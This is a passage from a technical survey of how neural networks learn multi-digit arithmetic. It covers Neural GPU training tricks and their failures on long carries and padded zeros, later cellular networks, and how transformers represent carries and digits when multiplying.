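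Dropout set a random 6% to 13.5% of the values in the grid to zero at every step. Even at 6%, a value that had to last 41 steps would have only about an 8% chance of never being zeroed. Kaiser and Sutskever suspect this made the networks store information redundantly. They found dropout necessary for training networks that could multiply 2,000-bit numbers.

Kaiser and Sutskever also apply a cutoff to the gates, replacing σ(x) with 1.2σ(x) − 0.1, limited to the range from 0 to 1. A gate can then be exactly 1, which an ordinary σ never reaches. This could matter for long inputs, since an entry that kept 99.9% of its value in each unit would have only about 0.03% left after the 8,002 units of a 2,000-bit problem. They report only a slight benefit in their own setup.

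Finally, they added random noise to the slopes during training and reduced it as the network made fewer mistakes. They considered this important, but Price and colleagues found that the noise was switched off in the released code.

Price and colleagues tested these techniques by changing one at a time. They trained each version on 13 tasks with about 15 random seeds per task, and counted the runs with less than 1% error, both on the training problems and on longer ones.

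| Version | 24 per cell: training | 24 per cell: longer | 128 per cell: training | 128 per cell: longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, without gradient noise | 70% | 41% | 99% | 53% |
| No cut-off | 58% | 29% | 99% | 45% |
| No dropout | 83% | 35% | 100% | 46% |
| One set of weights from the start | 67% | 44% | 77% | 62% |
| Gradient noise added | 72% | 43% | 100% | 53% |

Each figure covers about 195 runs, so differences of a few percentage points could be chance. Dropout seems to make the training problems harder to fit but the longer ones easier, at least in the smaller networks. Gradient noise shows no clear benefit. (The cut-off here may not be quite the same one, since Price and colleagues describe it as acting on tanh.)

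More surprisingly, the six sets of weights helped the larger networks with the training problems, but fewer runs succeeded on longer problems. This suggests that the technique mainly helps a network fit its training problems. It doesn't contradict Kaiser and Sutskever's result for multiplication, because the table averages over all 13 tasks.

The gates themselves made a larger difference. When Price and colleagues replaced the gated units with residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input, only 16% to 18% of the runs succeeded on longer problems.

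### The results and the 729 runs

Kaiser and Sutskever compared the Neural GPU with two recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and update an internal state. One was an LSTM, a common type with gates, with attention added, and the other was a stack-RNN, which uses a stack as extra memory. The table shows the percentage of test problems on which each network got every bit right.

| Task and length | Neural GPU | Stack-RNN | LSTM with attention |
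|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 20 bits | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Addition, 25 bits | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Addition, 100 bits | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Addition, 200 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, 2,000 bits | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplication, 20 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 25 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 200 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |
| Multiplication, 2,000 bits | 100% | not tested | 0% |

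The LSTM had about 200,000 weights, over six times as many as the Neural GPU, and Kaiser and Sutskever trained it with the same techniques, but it still couldn't learn the 20-bit multiplication problems in its training set. The LSTM is the only comparison for multiplication, so the table doesn't show how other designs of the time would have done. The tests stopped near 2,000 bits because of technical limits in the software.

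Each Neural GPU result comes from the best of 729 training runs. Kaiser and Sutskever tried every combination of three values for each of six settings (3⁶ = 729), including the learning rate and the amount of dropout, and gave each run a different random seed. Usually only a few of the networks worked without error at 2,000 bits, though many more worked at 40 or even 200 bits.

A product of two 2,000-bit numbers has up to 4,000 bits, and no network would get them all right by luck, even once in 729 tries. So the multiplication result isn't an accident of picking the best run. The comparison on addition is also fair in this respect, since the stack-RNN result is the best of 729 runs with different seeds. But picking the best run limits what we can conclude about training. A network that fits every problem up to 20 bits will usually fail somewhere before 2,000, and we can't tell from its performance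 on the training problems whether it will.

Networks with 128 numbers per cell produced the most runs that generalised, although Kaiser and Sutskever had expected smaller networks to do better. Averaging the outputs of five networks almost always gave perfect results on the binary tasks.

Multiplication also needed more data than addition. With only 100 examples per length, or about 2,000 in total, some networks learned to add numbers of up to 200 bits, but none learned to multiply well.

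Price and colleagues also found that networks with nearly perfect scores on long random numbers fail on some highly regular inputs, such as those in which a carry must pass through many places.

### What is known about the learned procedure

Atrubin's design shows that local updates can multiply long numbers, but it isn't evidence that the Neural GPU learned his method. Kaiser and Sutskever made a video of the grid at every step, with values of −1 in white, 1 in black and everything else in grey. For the simpler task of writing a sequence out twice, they say the video clearly shows the network moving part of the input down the grid at each step. They give no such description for multiplication.

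Other experiments give indirect clues. Kaiser and Sutskever trained a version with one column and 64 numbers per cell, and it also multiplied 2,000-bit numbers, so this kind of network doesn't need the grid's second dimension to multiply. The one-column version is even closer to Atrubin's line of cells. The success of averaging suggests that different networks make different mistakes, because averaging their outputs wouldn't remove the errors if they all followed the same faulty procedure.

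Price and colleagues also changed how the two numbers enter the grid. When they lined up the digits side by side, small networks learned addition more easily but multiplication less easily. The multiplication result is not what we would expect if the networks were learning something like Atrubin's method, which takes in matching bits in pairs. It might fit a method that slides one number past the other. If the numbers start end to end, sliding one in a single direction brings each of its bits past every bit of the other, but if they start side by side, it brings only about half the pairs together. However, the experiment measured how well the networks learned, not which method they used, and many other things could make one input format easier to learn from.

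To identify the procedure, researchers would need tests like those Nanda and colleagues ran on modular addition. They could look for stored bits, running totals and carries among the 96 numbers in each row, then change one of these quantities and check whether the answer changes as predicted. Neither Kaiser and Sutskever nor Price and colleagues report such tests, so their results show that some trained networks can multiply very long numbers, but not how the networks do it.

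## Where the Neural GPU's learned procedure fails

To find faults that random test problems miss, Price and colleagues tested trained Neural GPUs on numbers chosen to be difficult.

### Long carries

In binary addition, a carry starts in any column where both bits are 1. It passes through the next column if exactly one of the bits there is 1, and stops if both are 0. In 01111 + 00001, the carry starts in the rightmost column, passes through the next three and stops in the leftmost.

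When two random binary numbers are added, half of the columns have exactly one 1, so a carry passes through k columns in a row with probability 2⁻ᵏ, or about one in a million for 20 columns. About 500 carries start in a random sum of two 2,000-bit numbers, but only about one such sum in 2,100 contains a carry that passes through 20 columns. A network that can't carry that far will therefore pass almost any random test.

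Price and colleagues' networks got more than 99% of long random sums right, but they typically failed when a carry had to travel more than 20 places. Long carries are rare in random decimal sums because a carry passes through a column only if the two digits add up to 9, which happens in one column out of ten. Most decimal networks became unreliable after six digits. The 61 steps for two 30-digit numbers are more than enough for a value to cross the whole input, so a shortage of steps doesn't explain the failures.

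Price and colleagues tried to fix the failures on long carries by adding such carries to the training set. They kept their usual training numbers of up to 20 digits, so the carries could span at most 20 digits. The networks then usually handled carries of length 20, but not of length 30.

A few networks did much better by chance. The team trained a decimal addition network from 1,121 different random seeds and recorded the carry length at which each began to fail more than half the time. For 94% of the networks, this was between 7 and 9 digits, and almost none fell between 9 and 33. Another 5.5% lasted to at least 33 digits, about 1% to at least 52, and the best to 112.

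Price and colleagues estimate from this pattern that it would take 200 million runs to find a network that carries across 1,000 digits. A power law drawn through the percentages above gives only a few million runs, which is still impractical.

### Padded zeros and other regular numbers

The Neural GPU has similar problems with multiplication. Price and colleagues tested a network that correctly multiplied more than 99% of random pairs of 100-digit decimal numbers. It failed much more often on very symmetric numbers, and on pairs whose product is 10¹⁰⁰ or 10¹⁰⁰ − 1. Such products can require long carries. In 8 × 125 = 1,000, for example, every column adds up to a multiple of ten once the carry is added.

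The strangest failures involve small numbers with leading zeros, which don't change the correct product. The table shows some single-digit products with and without 99 leading zeros on each number.

| Problem | Without zeros | With 99 zeros | Last two digits with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 | right | right | 01 |
| 2 × 1 | right | wrong | 07 |
| 2 × 2 | right | wrong | 14 |
| 2 × 3 | right | wrong | 21 |
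| 2 × 4 | right | wrong | 28 |
| 3 × 5 | right | right | 15 |

The wrong endings are 7 × 1, 7 × 2, 7 × 3 and 7 × 4, as if the first number were 7 instead of 2. The wrong answers also contain a block of stray digits about 40 places further left. So the errors aren't random, but Price and colleagues don't explain them. One randomly chosen trained network failed on 38 of the 100 possible pairs of single digits when they were padded this way.

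Networks trained from different seeds fail on different padded pairs. Price and colleagues conclude that averaging several networks removes these errors, because the correct outputs of the others can outweigh one network's error. Averaging does not help with long carries, because all the networks fail on those. Kaiser and Sutskever's nearly perfect results from averaging five networks therefore probably don't extend to sums with long carries.

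### Larger networks and easier number bases

Kaiser and Sutskever did not manage to train a network for long decimal multiplication. Price and colleagues did, by enlarging the network and first training it in smaller number bases. A base-4 number, for example, uses only the digits 0 to 3. The same network learned to multiply in base 2, then in base 4, and finally in base 10. They summarise the results for three network sizes as follows:

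| Order of bases | 128 numbers per cell | 256 per cell | 512 per cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 only | fails | fails | struggles |
| 2, then 10 | fails | struggles | struggles |
| 2, then 5, then 10 | struggles | works | works |
| 2, then 4, then 10 | works | works | works |

Replacing base 5 with base 4 helped about as much as doubling the network from 128 to 256 numbers per cell. This is a little surprising because base 5 is closer to base 10 than base 4 is, though the step from base 2 is smaller with base 4.

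Across the team's 13 tasks, increasing the network's size from 128 to 256 numbers per cell did not make it succeed more often on longer problems. Larger networks also need more memory to train. Even a network with 128 numbers per cell did not fit into the 12 gigabytes of memory on the team's graphics card, so the team moved some intermediate values to the computer's main memory and used smaller batches.

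The order of training mattered for products of three binary numbers too. Networks couldn't learn these directly, and if they first learned products of two numbers, they fitted the three-number training problems but got every longer problem wrong. They solved some longer problems only when the number of factors varied at random during training. A network trained on 41-symbol expressions that mixed addition, subtraction, multiplication and division solved 30% of such binary expressions with 201 symbols.

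These methods let the Neural GPU learn more tasks, but they don't seem to fix its failures on regular numbers. The decimal multiplication network that failed on padded zeros was probably trained with such a curriculum, since direct training on decimals rarely worked.

### Freivalds and Liepins's redesign

Freivalds and Liepins (2017), in *Improving the Neural GPU Architecture for Algorithm Learning*, tried to make training faster and more reliable. They simplified the grid to a single column with 96 numbers per cell, the same amount of data per row as in the original. They also applied one gated unit per step instead of two, and used one set of weights from the start instead of six that gradually merge. The resulting network has more weights than the original, about 83,000 in its convolutions, but half as many layers. Their other main changes were:

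- **Diagonal gates.** In the original, an update gate can only keep a value in the same cell. In the redesign, this is true of a third of the numbers in each cell. The gates for the other two thirds copy values from the neighbouring cell on one side or the other. The network can thus move a digit along the column without having to recompute it at every step, which helps to bring together digits from distant parts of the input.
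- **Hard cutoffs.** The original's gates and new values follow smooth curves. Freivalds and Liepins replaced these curves with straight lines that stop abruptly at the ends of the range, so a value can easily be exactly 0 or 1. A unit beyond the cutoff has no slope and stops learning. To prevent this, they added a small penalty when a unit's input goes above 0.9 or below −0.9.
- **Training on all lengths at once.** Each step adds up the losses for short and long problems, so the network needs no curriculum. The learning rate is about five times the usual one.
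- **Gentler dropout.** Dropout affects only newly computed values, so it can't erase a value that a gate is preserving.

Five networks were trained on binary numbers of up to 20 bits and tested on 200-bit numbers. They reached 99% accuracy after about 800 training steps, compared with about 30,000 for the original design. Each step takes longer because it covers all the lengths, but the networks still reached 99% in less than 15 minutes.

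This accuracy is the share of correct bits, so a 4,000-bit product with 99% accuracy has about 40 wrong bits. On 2,000-bit numbers, all five networks got more than 90% of the bits right, and two got more than 99%. When Freivalds and Liepins counted whole answers, the best network made errors in 19 of 1,024 products at this length. Most of the networks also made a few errors on short problems, sometimes even on problems from the training set. The redesign makes a typical network much better, but the best of Kaiser and Sutskever's 729 networks made no errors, and none of these five matched it.

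The hard cutoffs mattered most. Without them, the networks fitted the training problems easily but did poorly on 200-bit numbers. Training was unstable with the cutoffs but without the penalty, and it was slower and less stable without the diagonal gates.

The redesigned network also learned decimal multiplication without being trained on a sequence of bases, but only when each decimal digit was written as four bits and the network had 192 numbers per cell. After training on 5-digit numbers, two of five networks reached more than 99% accuracy on 50-digit numbers. The longer encoding makes the computation about 16 times as large.

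Freivalds and Liepins report tests only on random numbers, not specifically on long carries or padded zeros. Hard cutoffs might help a carry travel further, because a value of exactly 1 doesn't have to fade, but their results can't confirm this.

### Later networks that carry further

A later network of a similar kind did pass a long-carry test. Wei (2026), in *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks*, trained a network with only 99 weights to add binary numbers. It applies one local rule to every position repeatedly, as the Neural GPU does, but it also replaces each cell's values with the nearest discrete symbol after every step, which removes small errors before they build up. It stops when the cells no longer change.

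After training on 16-bit numbers, the network correctly added 1 to a number made up of a million 1s, where the carry has to pass through every column. This took 1,000,001 steps, while a random sum of the same length took 22, so random sums are a weak test of carrying. However, Wei trained the network on the correct result of every step, using a rule he had written himself, so the network had to learn that rule rather than discover a way of adding from questions and answers.

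Wei used the same approach for multiplication in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026). A network with 321 weights, trained on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, made no errors on numbers up to 4,096 bits, and all ten random seeds succeeded. But the input grid already contains every partial product, so the network only has to move them into the right columns and add them up. The tests also used only random pairs, 50 for each of the longer lengths. At 4,096 bits, the network finished in 4,106 steps, about ten more than the partial products need to reach their columns, so few long carries can have remained once they got there.

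In *Differentiable Exact Learning*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026) used a different design, which extends their earlier work on networks that learn from step-by-step records. A small network reads one cell of a grid, writes a symbol there and moves to a neighbouring cell. After training on 25 records of binary additions and 100 of binary multiplications, it added 5,000-bit numbers and multiplied 1,000-bit numbers without an error in any test. The tests again included the repeated-digit numbers, because of Price and colleagues' findings.

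For addition, this repeated-digit test is easier than it looks because a carry never has to pass through a column that wouldn't have produced one anyway. In a sum such as 555 + 555, every column produces its own carry, and in 444 + 555 no column does. The team also extracted a simple step-by-step program from each of several trained networks and proved that it follows the correct procedure for numbers of any length, which covers the carries that the test misses. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs, and the team checked them. The proofs apply to the extracted programs, and extend to the networks only under further assumptions that the team tested but did not prove.

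### Nearly correct, or fitted to typical numbers?

The evidence suggests that most Neural GPUs learned a procedure for addition that is fitted to typical numbers. Since all cells share the same weights, a network that had learned the rule for a single column could apply it to the 30th column as easily as to the 5th. But the trained networks' success depends on how far the carry has already travelled. The carry signal might weaken with distance, or the network might process a block of neighbouring columns together and handle only the patterns that appeared in training. The gap between 9 and 33 digits in the 1,121 runs may mean that different networks use different methods, but Price and colleagues didn't examine the carry signal inside them.

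The distances also roughly match the training data. A set of binary sums as large as Kaiser and Sutskever's training set contains on average about 320 carries that pass through at least nine columns. The longest carry in a random 2,000-bit sum typically passes through about nine, so adding such numbers rarely requires a longer carry than those in training. A decimal set of the same size would contain about five carries through five or more columns and almost certainly none through seven. If Price and colleagues' training sets were similar, most of their decimal networks failed on carries just longer than any in their training data.

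Multiplication gives more reason to think that the networks learned something general. The middle column of a product adds up 20 partial products for 20-bit numbers but 2,000 for 2,000-bit numbers, so the network can't just reuse column totals it saw in training. The padded-zero errors differ from one network to the next, so they also look more like individual flaws in a mostly working procedure. But the multiplication networks fail on long carries too, so their procedure isn't fully general either.

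Even a complete set of short examples can't rule out a wrong procedure. Papazov and colleagues constructed a program for binary addition that matches the correct one at every step on all numbers of up to three bits, but stops too early on longer ones. Some of their networks were large enough to learn such a program, yet most of those still learned to add 5,000-bit numbers. Training thus often produces a general rule even when a wrong one would fit the examples equally well.

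It isn't clear why this worked so much better than it did for the Neural GPU. Wei's network and the one by Papazov and colleagues were both trained on the intermediate steps and had to write discrete symbols, so either change could be responsible. Freivalds and Liepins's network has hard cutoffs but learns only from questions and answers. Testing it on long carries would help separate the two explanations.

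## Multi-digit multiplication in transformers

The Neural GPU takes more steps when the numbers are longer, but a transformer runs through the same layers for every symbol it outputs. If it answers without writing out intermediate steps, it has to compute each digit of a product in one pass through those layers. Researchers have mostly studied this with products of two four-digit or five-digit numbers.

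### Why the middle digits are hardest

The table shows the school method for 5176 × 9739, with one row for each column of the answer. The running total is the sum of a column's partial products and the carry from the previous column.

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Running total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Tens | 63 + 18 | 5 | 86 | 6 | 8 |
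| Hundreds | 9 + 21 + 42 | 8 | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Thousands | 45 + 3 + 49 + 54 | 8 | 159 | 9 | 15 |
| Ten-thousands | 15 + 7 + 63 | 15 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Hundred-thousands | 35 + 9 | 10 | 54 | 4 | 5 |
| Millions | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0 | 5 |
| Ten-millions | none | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The product of 5,176 and 9,739 is 50,409,064. Rounding the problem to 5,200 × 9,700 gives 50,440,000, which has the right first three digits, and the last two digits depend only on 76 × 39. Neither shortcut gives the thousands or ten-thousands digit. The thousands column adds four partial products, which involve all eight input digits, plus a carry that depends on every column to the right.

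The carries are also larger than when adding two numbers, where a carry is always 0 or 1. In a product of two four-digit numbers, a carry can be as high as 35. A small mistake can also spread to the next digit. If the carry into the ten-thousands column were 14 instead of 15, the running total would be 99 instead of 100, and both this digit and the next would be wrong.

In *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that a one-layer transformer trained on products of five-digit numbers always got the units digit right and got the highest digit right 91% of the time. On six of the middle digits, its accuracy was between 9.5% and 13.4%, about the same as guessing.

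The same team also looked at problems whose second number has zeros in the middle, such as 40007. The two rows of partial products in the written multiplication then overlap in only two columns. Accuracy was 29% and 40% in those two columns and at least 85% in all the others, so the difficulty seems to come from adding overlapping partial products.

### Where ordinary training gets stuck

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. They wrote the inputs and the answer with the lowest digit first. On held-out problems, the network got about 1% of answers completely right, although 81% of individual digits were correct. A typical answer had one or two wrong digits. Accuracy was no better after 60 passes through the data, or in a network with 12 layers and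 eight heads.

The network quickly learned the units, tens and ten-millions digits, and later the hundreds digit. After that, only the other four digits still produced much training signal, but their loss stopped falling and the network never learned them. Bai and colleagues conclude that training had reached a local optimum, where small changes to the weights bring no improvement even though much better weights exist.

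Better weights do exist, because the same two-layer design reached 100% accuracy on 1,000 test problems when the team instead trained it with implicit chain-of-thought, a method from earlier work by Deng and colleagues. At first, each training example included written steps between the problem and the answer. For 12 × 34, these are the partial results 48 and 360 and their sum, 408. After every pass through the data, the team removed eight more symbols from the start of the steps, until only the problem and the answer were left. The finished network wrote its answers directly.

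Bai and colleagues compared the two networks in two ways. First, they changed one input digit at a time and measured how the logits for each answer digit responded. In the successful network, the middle answer digits responded to all the input digits they depend on, while in the other network some of these responses were missing. Second, they tried to read each column's running total from a weighted sum of the values inside the second layer, which worked much better in the successful network.

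### Storing and retrieving pairs of digits

To write the hundreds digit, a network has to combine three pairs of input digits: hundreds with units, tens with tens, and units with hundreds. It also needs the pairs from the tens and units columns to work out the carry.

In the successful network, each first-layer head attends to one digit of each number and stores the result at its current position in the text. For example, the position of the second number's hundreds digit stores two of the three pairs for the hundreds column, tens with tens and units with hundreds, and the position of its units digit stores the third. The position of the answer's units digit stores both pairs for the tens column. When the network is about to write the hundreds digit, second-layer heads attend to these positions and retrieve the stored results. Bai and colleagues call this pattern an attention tree and found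 similar trees for the other answer digits.

They describe the stored values as partial products, but the output of a head is only a weighted sum of two lists of numbers, one for each digit:

α × (list for the first digit) + (1 − α) × (list for the second digit)

Here α is the share of attention that goes to the first digit. Ten choices for each digit give 100 possible outputs. These form a Minkowski sum, the set of all sums of one point from each of two sets. In a three-dimensional picture, the outputs form ten clusters, and each cluster is a small copy of the overall arrangement. Each output identifies the two digits but doesn't give their product. The MLP layer would have to multiply them, as in modular addition with fixed attention, and Bai and colleagues don't trace that step.

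The digits form a pentagonal prism in the network's last layer. A wave of frequency 5 separates the five even digits from the five odd ones, putting each group on its own pentagonal face. Waves of frequency 2 set each digit's position on its face, so digits that differ by 5 are directly opposite each other. This arrangement identifies every digit by its parity and its remainder after division by 5, as in the Chinese remainder theorem.

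Bai and colleagues measured how well a constant and waves of frequencies 1, 2 and 5 fit the network's values for the ten digits. The median share of variance explained was 99% in the last layer, 95% in the output weights of the last MLP layer, and 84% in the embedding. The 84% is less impressive than it looks, because these waves would explain about 56% of the variance in ten random numbers. They also report a perfect fit after adding frequencies 3 and 4, but the full set of waves fits any ten numbers perfectly.

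### Training on the running total

Bai and colleagues next tested whether a network could learn without written steps if training directed it towards the carries. They attached an extra output to two heads in the second layer and trained it to predict every column's running total, which would be 54, 86, 80, 159 and so on in the example above. The two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy. It formed a similar attention tree and a head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

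This is still a large hint, because it supplies eight intermediate results for every problem. The experiment shows that two layers are enough and that gradient descent can find suitable weights with this help, but not whether a network can learn to multiply from answers alone.

### Spaces between the digits

Putting spaces between digits let another network learn most of the task from answers alone. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million weights, not counting the embedding, on a million products of numbers with up to four digits. The answers started with the highest digit. The best network got 89% of held-out problems completely right when the digits were spaced, as in "0 1 2 3", while accuracy without the spaces was 1%.

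Two other networks trained with spaces reached 80% and 78%, while the result without spaces comes from a single run. The researchers also made sure that products with many carries, which are rare among random problems, appeared often in training.

A transformer predicts each symbol from the position just before it. Without spaces, the position of an answer digit has to both represent that digit and compute the next one. With spaces, every digit has a position before it that can be devoted to computing it, which Satariyan and colleagues call its prediction slot. They consider this a plausible reason for the improvement, but the spaces also give the network more positions to compute with and may make the columns easier to line up. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

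Spaces aren't always necessary, however. Qiu and colleagues also trained deeper networks, which learned five-digit products without spaces or written steps:

| Network, trained on answers alone | Digits per number | First digit written | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues, 12 layers | 4 | lowest | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, no spaces | 4 | highest | 1% |
| Satariyan and colleagues, with spaces | 4 | highest | 78% to 89% |
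| Qiu and colleagues, one layer | 5 | either | 0% |
| Qiu and colleagues, deeper | 5 | highest | 79.1% |
| Qiu and colleagues, deeper | 5 | lowest | 99.9% |

It isn't clear why these deeper networks succeeded when a 12-layer network failed on shorter numbers, but the amount of data may be part of the reason. Bai and colleagues trained their networks repeatedly on the same 80,800 problems, while Qiu and colleagues describe a training procedure with about 320,000 randomly drawn ones. Whatever the reason, the local optimum seems to keep transformers from learning to multiply only in particular training setups.

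### The carry as an angle on a ring

Satariyan and colleagues examined how their best network represents the carry. For many problems, they collected the network's values at the position where it predicts the thousands digit, then reduced them to two dimensions. After the fourth of the six layers, the points formed a ring, and a point's angle corresponded to the carry into that column, from 0 to 30. After the last layer, the points were grouped by answer digit instead, so the network had converted the carry into the digit it would output.

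A ring could form without the network using it, so the researchers also changed the values at the slot. In 5176 × 9739, the partial products in the thousands column add up to 151 and the carry is 8, so the digit is 9. Suppose a second problem has the same column sum but a carry of 5. If we copy the values at the slot from the second problem into the first and the network answers 6, then the slot must have supplied the carry information.

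In the main test, the original problems had a carry of 10 and the copied values came from problems with a carry of 5. Copying the slot after the third, fourth and fifth layers produced the predicted digit in 46%, 67% and 84% of cases, respectively. Copying any single position after the first or second layer produced it in at most 11%. When the team varied the difference between the two carries, the digit shifted from the network's previous answer by the expected amount in 95% to 100% of cases.

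The carry takes a less direct route to the ten-thousands digit. Up to the fourth layer, copying the values at this digit's own slot had no effect. Copying the values at the hundred-thousands slot changed the ten-thousands digit as predicted in 36% to 39% of cases. Both digits depend on the same carry, and the hundred-thousands slot comes earlier in the text, so the network seems to assemble the carry there and pass it on. But even after the fifth layer, copying the ten-thousands slot alone worked in only 15% of cases, and the researchers haven't identified which heads pass the carry along.

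These tests also can't distinguish the carry from the running total. In nearly every pair, the two problems have the same column sum, so when the carry changes by 5, the running total does too. The slot may therefore hold the running total, as Bai and colleagues' successful network appears to do.

Most of the network's remaining mistakes are in the thousands and ten-thousands digits, and the predicted digit is almost always off by exactly 1. A carry that is off by 1 would cause this. So would a small error in the angle of the answer digit, because this network's embedding places the digits 0 to 9 in order around a circle.

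### Which digits a network learns first

With spaces, all three of Satariyan and colleagues' networks learned the answer's digits from the outside in, starting with the units and ten-millions, then the tens and millions, then the hundreds and hundred-thousands, and finally the two middle digits. Bai and colleagues saw a similar order when they trained on the running total, except that the hundred-thousands digit came last.

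This order makes the score for exact answers misleading during training. A network that has learned six of the eight digits perfectly but guesses the middle two gets only 1% of its answers completely right.

Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, found that the order in which transformers learn digits also depends on the operation. Transformers with 10.6 million weights, trained to multiply numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit, again learned from both ends. But those trained to add four numbers of up to three digits learned the highest digit first and the units digit last. They learned in the same order when they wrote the answer starting with the units digit, as people do on paper.

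Zhao and colleagues explain this by how much information each input digit gives about each answer digit. A large hundreds digit in one of the four numbers makes a large thousands digit in the sum more likely. A single units digit gives no information about the units digit of the sum, because the other three numbers could shift it to any value. An input digit helps predict the lower answer digits only once the carry into the next column is known, and the higher answer digits help to identify this carry.

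To test the explanation, they replaced the thousands digit of each training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The networks then failed to learn any of the lower digits. The networks also failed when the answers were correct but the thousands digit didn't count towards the loss, so the random labels weren't the only problem.

The same reasoning may explain why networks learn the units digit of a product early. A single input digit can reveal something about it, since the product is even if either number ends in an even digit. But this doesn't explain every result. When Qiu and colleagues trained a network to add two five-digit numbers, it learned the units digit of the sum first, although no single input digit reveals anything about that digit. Perhaps combining two digits is easy enough for a network to learn without such a clue, but combining four is not.

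### Written steps

Multiplication becomes much easier if a network can write down its working, because it gets another pass through its layers for every symbol it writes. Satariyan and colleagues' transformer reached 100% accuracy within 13,000 training steps when they included written working. Qiu and colleagues found that written working raised their one-layer network's accuracy from 0% to 80%, or to 99.6% if the answer also started with the lowest digit.

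*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) describes small transformers trained to multiply numbers with four, five or seven digits. After learning from written calculations, the same network produced both short answers that were essentially random guesses and long, fully worked answers that were correct.

However, the steps have to be small enough. In *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026), a network with about 10.6 million weights split 983 × 43 into (900 + 80 + 3) × (40 + 3). It could work out single products such as 900 × 40, but the format then required it to add all of them at once, and it answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. In the strict evaluation, it got no multi-digit products right, although it could add two numbers almost perfectly.

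### Longer numbers

The four-digit and five-digit results are for held-out problems of the same length as the training problems. Length generalisation has been harder for transformers. According to Papazov and colleagues, the best earlier methods let transformers handle arithmetic problems two to three times as long as those in training, with high but not perfect accuracy. These methods include reversing the digits, adding written steps and marking which digits belong to the same column.

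Other kinds of network have gone much further with the help of a tool. In *To Infinity and Beyond*, Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025) studied state-space models, which read one symbol at a time and keep what they have read in a memory of fixed size. After reading a problem, such a model can't give more different answers than its memory has states, so it must eventually fail as the answers get longer. Malach and colleagues prove that writing out steps doesn't remove this limit, but that a model can overcome it by repeatedly using an external memory.

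For arithmetic, they gave the models pointers that could move left or right through the text and read the digit there. They trained the models on complete records of the school method, including every pointer movement. The training problems multiplied a number of up to 10 digits by a one- or two-digit number. The table gives the greatest length at which each model solved more than 5% of the problems, and its accuracy at that length.

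| Model | Times one digit | Times two digits |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba (state-space model) | 1,000 digits, 100% | 1,000 digits, 100% |
| LSTM | 500 digits, 100% | 100 digits, 100% |
| Pythia (transformer) | 20 digits, 79% | 14 digits, 12% |
| Mistral (transformer, limited attention span) | 13 digits, 25% | 20 digits, 33% |

The second number never has more than two digits, so no column contains more than two partial products, however long the first number is. The experiment therefore doesn't test what makes ordinary multiplication hard, which is that the middle columns contain more partial products as both numbers get longer. Papazov and colleagues tested this harder case. After training on step-by-step records for numbers of at most five digits, their network made no errors on numbers of up to 600 binary or 180 decimal digits, the longest they could test.

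Wei argues that researchers have misidentified what makes multiplication hard. He says distant digits depend on one another only because we write numbers in a line, and that this dependence disappears if the partial products start out on a grid. His small cellular network supports this, since it multiplied 4,096-bit numbers using only local updates.

But the grid alone didn't help other architectures. Wei also trained transformers and a Mamba model on it. They learned to predict single steps perfectly, but when he applied their updates repeatedly to grids larger than those in training, accuracy fell to zero. They had trouble repeating a learned step reliably, a different problem from the one Bai and colleagues identified.

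### What current language models can do

Bai and colleagues noted that large language models such as GPT-4 still failed at four-digit products. Qiu and colleagues give GPT-4's accuracy as 13% on four-digit products and 5% on five-digit ones. Newer models do much better. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each scored 35 out of 35 on *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test, updated in June 2026, whose problems range from 12 × 12 to a product of two nine-digit numbers. As of May 2025, no model had solved the nine-digit problem.

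This test is too small to give a reliable error rate. Its hardest problem, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, is well known, and the product may appear in training data. The test also can't show whether the models found their answers in one pass or reasoned at length first.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, made models answer immediately, without written steps. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5-397B got 90.6% of four-digit products right. This is close to the accuracy of Satariyan and colleagues' best network, a far smaller model that learned only multiplication.

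Much smaller language models still struggle when they answer directly. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) tested five models on 16,991 products. Qwen3.5-2B got 56.4% right overall, but only 26.5% when both numbers had three digits. Gemma-4-E2B got 2.6% of those three-digit problems right.

When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity as the right one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% for random errors. But in the two highest columns, most of its errors were off by 1, like those of the network with spaces.

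The pentagonal prism that Bai and colleagues found is one possible explanation for the tens digits, because it represents parity separately from the rest of the digit. An error in the position on the pentagon could then change the digit without changing whether it is even or odd. Bolton and colleagues also suspect that the model represents parity more reliably than the exact digit, but they did not examine its internal values, only its answers. The pattern was weaker in two other Qwen models and absent from the Llama and Gemma models.

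## How large language models add

Researchers have found waves in many language models, although the models' training doesn't obviously require them. Language models learn by predicting the next piece of ordinary text, and only a small part of that text is arithmetic. The sums in it also have no modulus, so 36 + 59 is 95 and nothing wraps around.

A language model reads text as tokens, which can be words, parts of words or short numbers. In most of the studies below, each number fits into a single token and the model must answer immediately, so it has to find the sum in one pass through its layers. These studies usually describe a wave by its period, the number of steps before it repeats. On a ring of p numbers, a wave of frequency k has a period of p/k.

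### Rough size and last digit

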